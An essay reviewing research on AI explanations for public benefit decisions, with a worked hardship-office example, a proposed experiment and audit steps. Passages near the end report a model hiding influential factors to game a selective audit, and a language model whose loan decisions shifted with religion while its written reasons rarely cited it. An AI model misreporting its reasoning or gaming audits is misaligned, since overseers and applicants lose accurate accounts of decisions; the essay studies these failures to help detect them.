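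Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. In five of them, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern is impressive, but it isn't an independent test of Fok and Weld's theory, because they developed the theory to explain these results and decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking.

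On this view, an explanation need not be faithful to help with a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards, as judges sometimes do, but others can still use a good justification to check the answer. A complete list of a large model's weights would be faithful but would not help anyone decide a single case. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people understand an AI better over time and are useful for debugging and audits.

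This argument works less well for the hardship officer. The officer can check whether the applicant missed the appointments, but can't confirm from the file that the applicant will misuse the money. Fok and Weld make the same point about reoffending, which no one can predict perfectly from a person's record. Their theory therefore implies that an explanation of a risk score will rarely improve the decision much.

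People can check an explanation successfully and still miss the problem. In a variation on the maze, the AI says which of three exits is closest and draws the path to it. The path may be valid, but nobody can tell whether it is the shortest without seeing the paths to the other two exits. Similarly, the officer can confirm every missed appointment without learning that the district affected the AI's output. To find that out, the officer needs a comparison or a faithful explanation.

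Fok and Weld also consider only how well people perform the task. If people from the district did misuse grants more often, using the district could make the officer's decisions more accurate, but the officer would still not be permitted to base a decision on it.

### What explanations add to the advice

Adding an explanation to AI advice improves people's performance only slightly on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles about tasks in which people chose between fixed options. People who had AI advice with an explanation outperformed people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people who had the advice alone by only 0.09. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an explanation did better than about 54% of people who had the advice alone, where 50% would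 mean no difference.

Even this may be an overestimate. In the studies with the least risk of bias, the advantage of explanations over advice alone was 0.05, which could easily be due to chance, compared with 0.28 in the studies with the most. The type of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11 and counterfactual explanations −0.02, but the estimate for counterfactuals was uncertain enough to be consistent with a modest benefit or a modest harm.

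An average this small can hide cases in which explanations help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier studies. In one, people tried to spot deceptive texts, and all three types of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether texts were positive or negative, and explanations hardly helped. The paper attributes this to the fact that most readers can already recognise a positive text, so they learned little from the explanations. It recommends first testing people without explanations to find out what they are missing.

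This seems to contradict Fok and Weld, who list deceptive reviews among the tasks where explanations don't allow checking. But it is easier for an explanation to improve people's accuracy than to help them beat the AI. When the AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, an explanation can raise their scores just by getting them to agree with the AI more often. To rule this out, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the AI was wrong.

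Explanations can also help people decide when to delegate a task. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which domain experts made predictions for money and could delegate each one to an AI. Experts who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, so they delegated more often and more effectively. But an official who has wisely delegated a decision may still be unable to explain it to the person it affects.

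Explanations can improve the fairness of decisions as well as their accuracy. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people without expertise made parole decisions on their own, with an AI's recommendation, and with both a recommendation and an explanation about fairness. The cases varied the prisoner's sex, ethnicity and record of reoffending, so the researchers could see whether sex or ethnicity affected the decisions. In the experiment, the fairness explanations made decisions fairer. The hardship officer needs this kind of help because the officer is missing a fact about unequal treatment.

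### When people accept wrong advice

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested how people respond to fluent explanations of wrong answers. In the study, 308 American adults each saw eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, with answers they were told came from an AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants then gave their own answer, said how confident they were, and rated how well Theta had justified its answer.

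| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Confidence when it was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 4.9 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.5 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 5.4 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 5.6 |

The explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. People agreed with so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong on their own.

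Theta was right half the time, so anyone who always agreed with it would have scored 50%. We calculate from the published figures that participants scored about 48% with only an explanation, 53% with only sources, and 52% with both. Adding an explanation to the sources made people more confident but not more accurate.

The ratings of Theta's justifications are more worrying for anyone who has to write a letter. When an answer came with only an explanation, participants rated the justification 5.52 out of 7 on average if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. An office that asked its officers to rate explanations like these would learn almost nothing about which ones to believe.

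Participants were less likely to be misled when an explanation contradicted itself. For example, one of Theta's explanations had more than two thirds of South Americans living in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. The explanation that cites only the missed appointments is consistent, and what it states is true, so the officer has no such warning.

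*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a better result from an experiment with 208 people. Participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict on whether it was true, the AI's confidence and two short documents they could open in the same window. For each claim, they decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third read only a restatement of the verdict and confidence score. People used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, and the type of explanation made no significant difference.

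The researchers suggest that people could resist wrong explanations because the evidence was in front of them. In earlier studies, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources, but here 64% opened both documents for every claim. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." The researchers' suggestion is plausible, but everyone in the experiment had the evidence, so the results don't show what would have happened without it. Participants could also reject the AI's verdict easily, because "do more research" didn't commit them to an answer. An officer with a queue of applicants may not have that option.

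Even here, explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence. In the group without a real explanation, 83% of people opened all of it, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. This did little harm with two short documents, but an officer working through a long benefits file might skip the hospital letter.

In an early version of the task, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true and gave them unlimited time. Some people read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit to get them to pay attention to the AI. When the evidence is short and easy to find, people may not need an explanation from the AI.

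### Lawyers and doctors

Experiments whose tasks have right and wrong answers can't show whether an explanation would help someone justify a decision. A few studies have given explanations to professionals who have to justify their decisions.

In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues asked nine experts in European data protection law to imagine that they were legal advisers at a bank that had used a model to refuse a customer credit. The experts judged whether various explanations would let the customer understand and contest the refusal. Six experts also gave interviews.

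| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Could the customer use it to contest the refusal? | Could the customer use it to check that the refusal was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, averaged over all customers | 9 | No | No |
| SHAP, for this customer | 8 | Evenly divided | No |
| DiCE, which shows changes that would have led to approval | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE, which gives a rule for the refusal and a rule for approval | 4 | No or unsure | Divided |

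Most of the experts found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete, although they work on these questions for a living. One said of SHAP's chart for all customers that it did not seem possible to "build up a coherent argument solely on this explanation". Another said DiCE's explanation "seems great to make a customer happy" because it tells customers how to improve their chances, but did not see how it would help anyone find out whether the bank had discriminated. Bob's advice to Alice to earn more had the same limitation.

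State and colleagues showed each expert two refusals, one where the model had correctly predicted that the customer was a high risk and one where it was wrong. The experts' answers hardly differed between the two cases. One expert explained that they needed to know how the model worked, whatever the result. That is reasonable, but it means that an expert's approval of an explanation is no evidence that the refusal was correct.

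Nine experts are too few to represent the profession, and State and colleagues don't suggest that they do. The experts also judged the charts and tables as if the bank would send them to the customer, so a lawyer who found a SHAP chart useless for the customer might still have found it useful for drafting a letter.

In *Explainable artificial intelligence, lawyer's perspective*, legal professionals rated how accurately three methods, including LIME and SHAP, explained a model that classified legal texts. Lawyers are well placed to judge whether a highlighted passage is legally relevant. But as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people can't tell by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful to the model, so these ratings measure only whether the explanations look right to a lawyer.

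Doctors have a similar need. Ferreira and Monteiro discuss CheXplain, a prototype chest X-ray system for doctors who are not radiologists. It marks the places on an X-ray that the AI examined and shows other X-rays for comparison, so that doctors can see whether they and the AI mean the same thing by a "definite" abnormality. If the AI finds what the doctor already suspected, the doctor can cite the finding to justify the next step in treatment, and the comparison images would help explain this to a colleague. Ferreira and Monteiro argue from the prototype's design, not from a comparison of the justifications doctors gave with and without it.

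The best evidence from ordinary workplaces comes from interviews, such as those Lee and colleagues held with bankers who explain loan refusals to customers. Interviews like these show what people think they need. Testing whether the help they describe would improve what they tell customers would require an experiment in which only some bankers receive it.

### Knowing that someone will ask

Having to answer for a decision could make officers more careful, which is one of the traditional purposes of giving reasons. It could also make them follow the adviser more if, like the recruiting director, they feel they need to defend a decision only when it departs from the adviser's recommendation.

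Studies of financial incentives give some idea of how much greater care would help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer a question. People with access to AI advice almost never declined, although the advice was usually wrong. In the experiments that paid for accuracy, people asked for advice less, answered more accurately and were somewhat more willing to say that they didn't know, but still far less willing than people without AI. This reliance on AI advice is striking because people normally give advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view.

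A benefits officer can do the equivalent of saying "I don't know" by writing to the applicant to ask why they missed the appointments. If small payments only partly restored people's willingness to admit doubt, a general reminder that officers are accountable may not do much better. But an officer who has to face the applicant or a judge has more at stake than a small payment, and has to give an argument as well as an answer. We can't tell from these experiments what difference that would make.

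Officers also have little reason to expect that following an AI's advice will reduce their blame more than following a colleague's would. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers judged people who had followed or ignored advice to act selfishly or generously. When someone followed selfish advice, observers gave the adviser an average responsibility score of 35.7 if it was an AI and 37.8 if it was a human, a tiny difference compared with how much observers disagreed with one another. They also did not punish people less for following a human than for following an AI.

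### The missing experiment

None of these experiments had independent assessors grade reasons that people wrote for someone else after using an AI adviser. Experiments that do this seem to be rare. Even basic testing with users is uncommon. State and colleagues cite a survey which found that researchers had evaluated only 20% of explanation methods with users.

Some studies come close to testing this. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), 129 students accepted or rejected AI suggestions about their writing one at a time, and about half, chosen at random, also wrote a short reason for each choice. Because both groups decided on each suggestion separately, any difference between them would come from writing the reasons. But the students were deciding about their own work, not another person's claim. In *Vichara* (2026), three Indian advocates rated 100 explanations of appeal judgments for clarity,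 linking and usefulness, but language models had written the explanations.

An experiment that combined these approaches could use caseworkers who already write decision letters. Researchers would assign them at random to five groups, all of which decide the same kinds of hardship applications:

| Group | What the officer sees besides the file |
|---|---|
| No adviser | Nothing |
| Score | The risk score and recommendation |
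| Partial explanation | The score, and a fluent explanation that cites only the missed appointments |
| Full explanation | The score, and an explanation that the recommendation depended on both the appointments and the district |
| Evidence | The score, and links to every document about the appointments, including any excuse |

The files would include pairs of applicants who differ only in where they live, much as the parole experiment varied sex and ethnicity. In some files, a hospital letter would excuse the missed appointments, so that refusal would clearly be wrong. Before the main task, officers would decide a few practice cases and learn the correct answers, which would give them some experience of their adviser, as officers in real offices have. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) similarly begins by showing people how an adviser performs on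 four questions.

Every officer would write a letter for each refusal. Half of each group would know from the start that they would have to defend their letters to a senior official without access to the adviser. The rest would expect the office only to file their letters.

Lawyers who don't know which group an officer was in would then grade the letters against the files. They would check whether the facts in each letter are true, whether the ground is permitted, and whether the letter answers the applicant's best argument. At least two lawyers should grade each letter, so the researchers can measure how much the graders disagree. Grading for clarity alone would reward good prose, and the ratings of Theta's justifications show how misleading such grades can be. The researchers could also ask people who have claimed benefits to draft an appeal from each letter, and count how many find the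 real weakness in the decision.

The researchers can't tell whether a letter is sincere by grading it, so they would need a removal test for people. Some officers in the score group would get a file with missed appointments and a score of 50. Others would get the same file and score, but with a perfect attendance record on the first page. If 60% of the first set refuse the grant, and 55% of the second set refuse it but cite something else, then the score is probably producing most of the refusals and the officers are finding reasons for them afterwards.

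To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 50% to 40%, the researchers would need about 385 independent decisions in each group. But decisions by the same officer tend to be alike, so they would need more. If each officer decides eight relevant files and the correlation between those decisions is 0.1, they would need 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7 times as many decisions, or about 82 officers in each group and 410 in total. The lawyers could grade a random sample of the letters.

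The three views of explanation predict different results. If letters from the partial explanation group earn the same grades as letters from the full explanation group, and officers in both groups treat people inside and outside the district alike, the extra faithfulness made no difference to these applicants. If the grades are the same but only the partial explanation group refuses people from the district more often, the letters conceal the unequal treatment that defenders of faithfulness fear. If officers without an adviser answer the senior official's questions best, this would support the view that officials should do their own reasoning. The evidence group might earn good grades and answer the questions well but still treat people inside and outside the district differently, because a complete set of documents about one applicant's appointments doesn't show how the adviser scored anyone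 else.

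## How to design and test an explanation for both standards

An office that has to buy or build an adviser this year can't wait for that experiment. It can still design an explanation for both standards, faithfulness and adequacy, and test it on its own files. The work goes in this order:

1. List the permitted grounds and the findings that each one requires.
2. Show the evidence for and against each finding, with links to the file.
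3. Disclose any factor that changed the advice but is not a permitted ground.
4. Have the officer write the reasons.
5. Keep the prompts, versions and outputs in the record.

### List the grounds and findings

Lawyers and experienced caseworkers should write the list before anyone chooses a model. Suppose the hardship rules say that the office may refuse someone who has missed two appointments without a good reason. To refuse on this ground, an officer has to find that the office told the applicant about both appointments, that the applicant missed both, and that there was no good reason either time. Because the rule says "may", the officer also has to explain why refusal is appropriate. The applicant's district is not on this list, so any mention of it in the adviser's output is a sign of an error.

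Designers can also build the adviser around the list. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) describes a system for benefit claims that uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked conditions with probabilities attached. It outputs a trace showing which legal conditions it assessed, the evidence for each and the probability of the outcome. The trace records the calculation, so nobody has to reconstruct it afterwards with a tool such as SHAP. But someone has to choose which conditions go into the network and how they affect one another, and the paper acknowledges that these are legal choices. The officer also has to turn a probability into a finding. If the system gives a 60% probability that the applicant had no good reason, the officer may need to write to the applicant and ask.

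### Show the evidence for and against

In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the evidence for and against that idea and any alternative you suggest, but never gives you an answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. Most AI advisers work like Bluster, but Miller wants them to work like Prudence, an approach he calls hypothesis-driven decision support or "evaluative AI".

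In his example, a doctor examines a mark on a patient's skin. The tool narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor picks one to explore. For basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the tool lists the mark's colour, its position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for. It lists asymmetry, itchiness and a recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then explore the other two diagnoses before choosing one.

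In the hardship office, the officer could ask about each finding needed for a refusal:

| Finding | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The office told the applicant about both appointments | Letters of 20 February and 6 March | None found |
| The applicant missed both | Attendance register, 3 and 17 March | None found |
| There was no good reason on 3 March | No reason on file | None found |
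| There was no good reason on 17 March | No call to rearrange | Hospital discharge on 16 March |

Each entry would link to the document, so the officer could check it in seconds. "None found" means only that the tool found nothing. The applicant may have explained the first absence to the officer by phone, and Miller says the record should include evidence the person used but the tool never had.

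Experiments on this approach have had mixed results. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who used the approach made better decisions than people who received recommendations, took about as long, and relied less on the AI when it was wrong. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no significant improvement. Participants estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. Those who could click to see evidence for and against engaged with it only superficially. *From Evidence to Decision* showed some evidence without a click, which may partly explain the difference. An office should therefore display the table by default.

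Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, studied how much evidence people require before they say yes. In their experiment, 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received a recommendation said yes on weaker evidence than people without AI, and those who also received an explanation lowered their standard the most. People who received evidence without a recommendation had about the same standard as people without AI. They also took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, versus 28.9 for people who received only a recommendation.

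If officers react the same way, a recommendation to refuse would lead them to refuse on weaker evidence, and the office's overall accuracy might not reveal it. However, word puzzles are very different from benefit files, and the participants were not caseworkers. Miller also acknowledges that Prudence requires more work, which people prefer to avoid, and that they may ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations. He recommends the approach for medium- or high-stakes decisions when the decision maker has time to explore the options, but accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale. An office that gives each officer a few minutes per application would therefore have to change its workload as well as its software.

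*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal version. The system would draw a graph of the evidence for and against each option, give each piece of evidence a weight, and calculate a ranking of the options. A person who disagreed could change a weight or add evidence and see how the ranking changed. Yin and colleagues say that practical work on evaluative AI is still at an early stage, and they have not tested their proposal on users. They point out that explanations taken from the graph are faithful by definition, since the graph produces the ranking. That is true of the calculation, but not necessarily of how the weights were chosen. If a language model supplied them, it might give the hospital letter less weight when the applicant lives in the district. A ranking with "refuse" at the top is also hard to distinguish from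 a recommendation.

The plain evidence table has a similar weakness, because a model might search less thoroughly for excuses in some people's files. The office therefore has to test both the table and the score for the district's influence.

### Disclose the other factors

Whenever the adviser recommends refusing an application, the office should run the removal test on each factor that the law excludes. If the recommendation changes, the office should add a sentence to the explanation disclosing the change. It should also consider withholding the recommendation in that case and giving the officer only the evidence table, because people find it hard to ignore a number they have seen. If recommendations repeatedly change under this test, the office needs to repair or replace the adviser.

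Factors that nobody thought to list are harder to test for. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for such factors in language models that make decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. One model reads some of the applications and suggests factors that might matter. For each factor, the system writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without, and counts how often the decision changes in each direction. It then checks whether the deciding model's written reasoning cited the factor.

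In one example, two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rejected one and approved the other. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the first and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the second. A lawyer who read only one of these explanations in a letter would have had no reason to object. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and when the decision changed, it cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

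To test their method, Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model 40 secret biases through its instructions, and the method found 34. It can miss small effects and factors that the first model doesn't suggest. Some of the rewritten applications may also differ in more than one respect. The method doesn't show whether a factor is legitimate, so the office has to compare the results with its list of permitted grounds.

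Testing only the factors that the explanation names is a mistake, though it might save an office money on these reruns, as *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows. In the paper's setup, a model reports how often changing each factor would change its answer. An auditor measures this for some factors by changing them and rerunning the model, and the model loses points equal to the square of the difference between the reported and measured rates.

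Suppose every factor changes the answer half the time, and the auditor reruns the model three times for each factor checked. Three reruns give only a rough measurement, so even a model that accurately reports 0.5 loses an average of 0.25 ÷ 3, or about 0.08 points, per check. A model that reports 0 loses an average of about 0.33 points per check. But if the auditor checks only the factors reported as important, a model that reports 0 for every factor is never checked and loses no points.

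In simulations where the auditor favoured factors with high reported importance, a model that maximised its points hid 36.9% of the factors. When the auditor reserved 10% of the checks for factors chosen regardless of the report, about 98% of the model's reporting was truthful. The right share of such checks depends on the model. In the example above, hiding everything would bring a smaller penalty than honesty unless more than a quarter of the checks ignored the report, because each check penalises a dishonest model four times as heavily.

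Real language models followed these incentives when shown the points for each choice, but much less when they had to work out the best choice themselves. The danger is therefore greatest if a supplier trains or selects its adviser using the audit results. Zhang and colleagues also change one factor at a time, which can miss factors that matter only in combination. An office should test the excluded factors in every recommended refusal, change likely stand-ins together, and use some of the remaining checks to test factors chosen at random.

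### Let the officer write, then check the letter

The officer should reach a provisional decision from the evidence before seeing any score, and then write the reasons. The letter should state the ground, the findings, the evidence for them and the answer to the applicant's best argument. In the hardship case, it should explain why leaving hospital the day before was or wasn't a good reason to miss the appointment on 17 March. Software can correct the spelling or translate the letter afterwards. Writing the reasons takes longer than signing a draft, so an office that bought an adviser to save writing time will save less than it expected.

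Software can also check the finished letter against the law. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a checker for notices from CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. A language model translates the regulations into logical rules and the reasons in the notice into the same form. A program called a solver then checks whether the rules, the facts of the case, the reasons and the outcome can all be true together. If they can't, it identifies the rules involved in the contradiction.

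In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. His monthly income was $2,678.41 ($728.11 in earnings and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits), above the $2,082 limit used in the check. The solver found no contradiction. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the same explanation, the solver identified the income rule as the problem.

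They did this with 50 cases from appeal hearings and reported an overall accuracy of 97.7%. The checker was worse at identifying the relevant rules. On a scale where 1 means it found every relevant rule and no others, its scores ranged from 0.51 for income cases to 0.83 for citizenship cases.

Reversing the outcome creates an unusually obvious error, since few officers would approve a claim because the applicant earned too much. The researchers also chose cases that depended on a single rule, and they have not tested the checker in a working benefits office. They acknowledge that logical rules cannot fully capture open-ended standards, such as what counts as a good reason for missing an appointment.

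Consistency with the rules is also a weak requirement. A solver given only the rule that a high income makes people ineligible would find no contradiction in a letter that refused benefits because of the applicant's hair colour. To catch this, the office would have to add a rule that only the listed grounds can justify refusal. Even then, the checker would pass a letter that cited the missed appointments, because it tests only the stated reasons, not what drove the advice. The checker is most useful as a quick test before the letter goes out, with any letter that fails going back to the officer.

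### Keep a record of the case and the system

For each case, the office should keep the file as the adviser received it, the prompt, the model's version and settings, every output, and the results of the removal tests. It should also keep the officer's provisional decision and final reasons. Miller would also record which options the officer rejected and why. Such records were crucial in the humanities grants case. The office should run the tests at the time of the decision, because it may not be able to rerun the model if the supplier retires it.

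A case record doesn't show whether the system works well in general. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that American agencies also keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system they rely on, as part of the record that courts review. Among other things, it would cover:

- what the system does, and whether the people who review its output really use their discretion
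- where its data came from
- how well it performs for different groups, and how it fails under stress tests
- what explanations it provides, and their known limitations
- how it has changed, and who is responsible for it
- what the supplier refuses to disclose

If an update substantially changed the outcomes, the factors behind them or the effects on particular groups, the agency would have to revise the dossier, give notice and explain the expected impact. Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency followed a defined audit procedure, including independent checks. An applicant could still win by showing a specific flaw the audit missed.

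A dossier with a table of recommendations by district would have exposed the problem with the original hardship adviser, but only if someone had chosen to compare districts. Even a good dossier can't show that an officer considered the hospital letter, so courts should not extend the presumption to the officer's reasons.

Caputo concedes that if the cost of audits rises with the complexity of the systems, the dossier will just become another layer of procedure. If suppliers claim that important details are trade secrets, he suggests that they disclose them confidentially to the court and, where appropriate, to the challenger's experts. He argues that a system nobody can evaluate should not make decisions that affect people's rights.

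### Three versions of the hardship explanation

The original adviser's explanation could take any of these forms:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Attribution only | "Risk score 50. Starting score 10, missed appointments +25, district +15." |
| Fluent reasons only | "The applicant missed appointments on 3 and 17 March and did not call to rearrange. The rules allow refusal for two absences without a good reason." |
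| Both | "The applicant missed appointments on 3 and 17 March and did not call to rearrange. The hospital discharged them on 16 March. The rules allow refusal for two absences without a good reason. The adviser recommended refusal only because the applicant also lives in this district, which is not a permitted ground. Disregard the recommendation." |

From the attribution alone, the officer can see that the district affected the score and should be suspicious of it. They could lawfully refuse the grant after reading the file and making the necessary findings, but they could not give the attribution as their reasons, because it contains no dates or legal rule and doesn't show whether the recommendation would have been different without the district.

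The fluent version gives the officer a ground for refusal that they can check. If the officer confirms both absences and decides there was no good reason for either, they could lawfully refuse on that ground, and a reviewer would probably accept the letter's reasons. But the officer would not know about the hospital unless they searched the file. They also could not safely treat the adviser's recommendation as extra support for refusal, because the recommendation depended on the district. And if the law required the office to explain how the adviser reached its result, this version would not help.

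An officer with the third version could refuse the grant because of the missed appointments, pay it, or ask the applicant about 17 March. The adviser's recommendation would not be a lawful reason to refuse. Because of the disclosure, an officer who follows the recommendation anyway can no longer claim to have been misled.

Before refusing an applicant, the officer should know how the office treats similar applicants from other districts. The explanation could add, for example, "The office paid 46 of the last 50 applicants from other districts who had two unexplained absences." The officer would then need a good reason to treat this applicant differently.

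### A pilot of 200 refusals

The figures in this pilot are invented. The hardship office has replaced its simple adviser with a language model that reads the whole file, so the district may determine the recommendation in some cases but not others. After a trial period, the office selects 200 refusals in which the officer followed the model's recommendation.

A panel of benefits lawyers compares each letter with the file, without seeing the adviser's output or any test results. It finds the reasons adequate in 180 cases. Engineers then run the removal test and find that a non-permitted factor decided the advice in 30 cases. The panel had passed 27 of those 30 letters.

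| | Adequate reasons | Inadequate reasons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No non-permitted factor decided the advice | 153 | 17 | 170 |
| A non-permitted factor decided the advice | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Only 153 refusals, or 76.5%, pass both tests, while an office that used only the panel would report 90%. If the 200 are a random sample, the share of all such refusals that would pass both tests is probably between 70% and 82%.

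The panel passed 27 of the 30 letters where a non-permitted factor had decided the advice and 153 of the 170 others, a rate of 90% in both groups. The office therefore could not tell from the panel's approval whether a non-permitted factor had decided the advice.

The 27 refusals may be right, since the officers may have had good reasons of their own. Officers who have not seen the advice should decide these cases again. If they would pay most of the grants, the adviser has probably led officers to refuse grants they should have paid. In the 17 cases where only the letter failed, the office should first find out whether the officer explained a sound decision badly or ignored something important, such as a hospital letter.

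Each test misses other problems. The panel can't tell whether an officer believed the reasons in the letter, or whether the office paid someone else with the same record. Its members may also misread a rule in the same way the officers did.

The removal test can miss factors that nobody tested and stand-ins that remain in the file. It also doesn't show whether the facts are true. If the adviser invented a missed appointment and recommended refusal because of it, the advice would depend on a permitted ground and pass the test, but the panel should notice that the appointment isn't in the file.

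If the model also changed its recommendation on 5% of reruns of an unchanged file, about 10 of the 200 refusals could seem to depend on the district by chance. The engineers should therefore rerun each original file several times before they change anything.

Both tests also looked only at refusals, so the office should add a sample of successful applications for comparison.

### Signs of failure

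After the pilot, an office should watch for signs that the explanations or the officers' reviews have stopped working:

- Letters describe the facts of different cases in identical words. It is normal to repeat the legal rule, but applicants rarely have identical circumstances.
- Officers almost never override the adviser.
- Officers approve long files faster than anyone could read them.
- The "evidence against" column is nearly always empty.
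- Explanations never mention a non-permitted factor, although the removal tests keep finding them.
- Applicants win appeals with documents that were already in the file.
- The refusal rate jumps after a software update.

Caputo also recommends monitoring how quickly officers approve the adviser's recommendations and how often they override them. He warns that an officer who overrides recommendations apparently at random may not be reviewing cases properly either.

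An override rate means little unless the office knows how often the adviser is wrong. If the adviser is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and officers override it five times, they have missed at least 95 errors. If it is wrong in only five cases, the same five overrides could have caught every error. To test whether officers catch errors, the office can give them practice files in which a hospital letter clearly excuses both absences but the adviser still recommends refusal. If many officers refuse anyway, the office should switch off the recommendations until it has fixed the problem.
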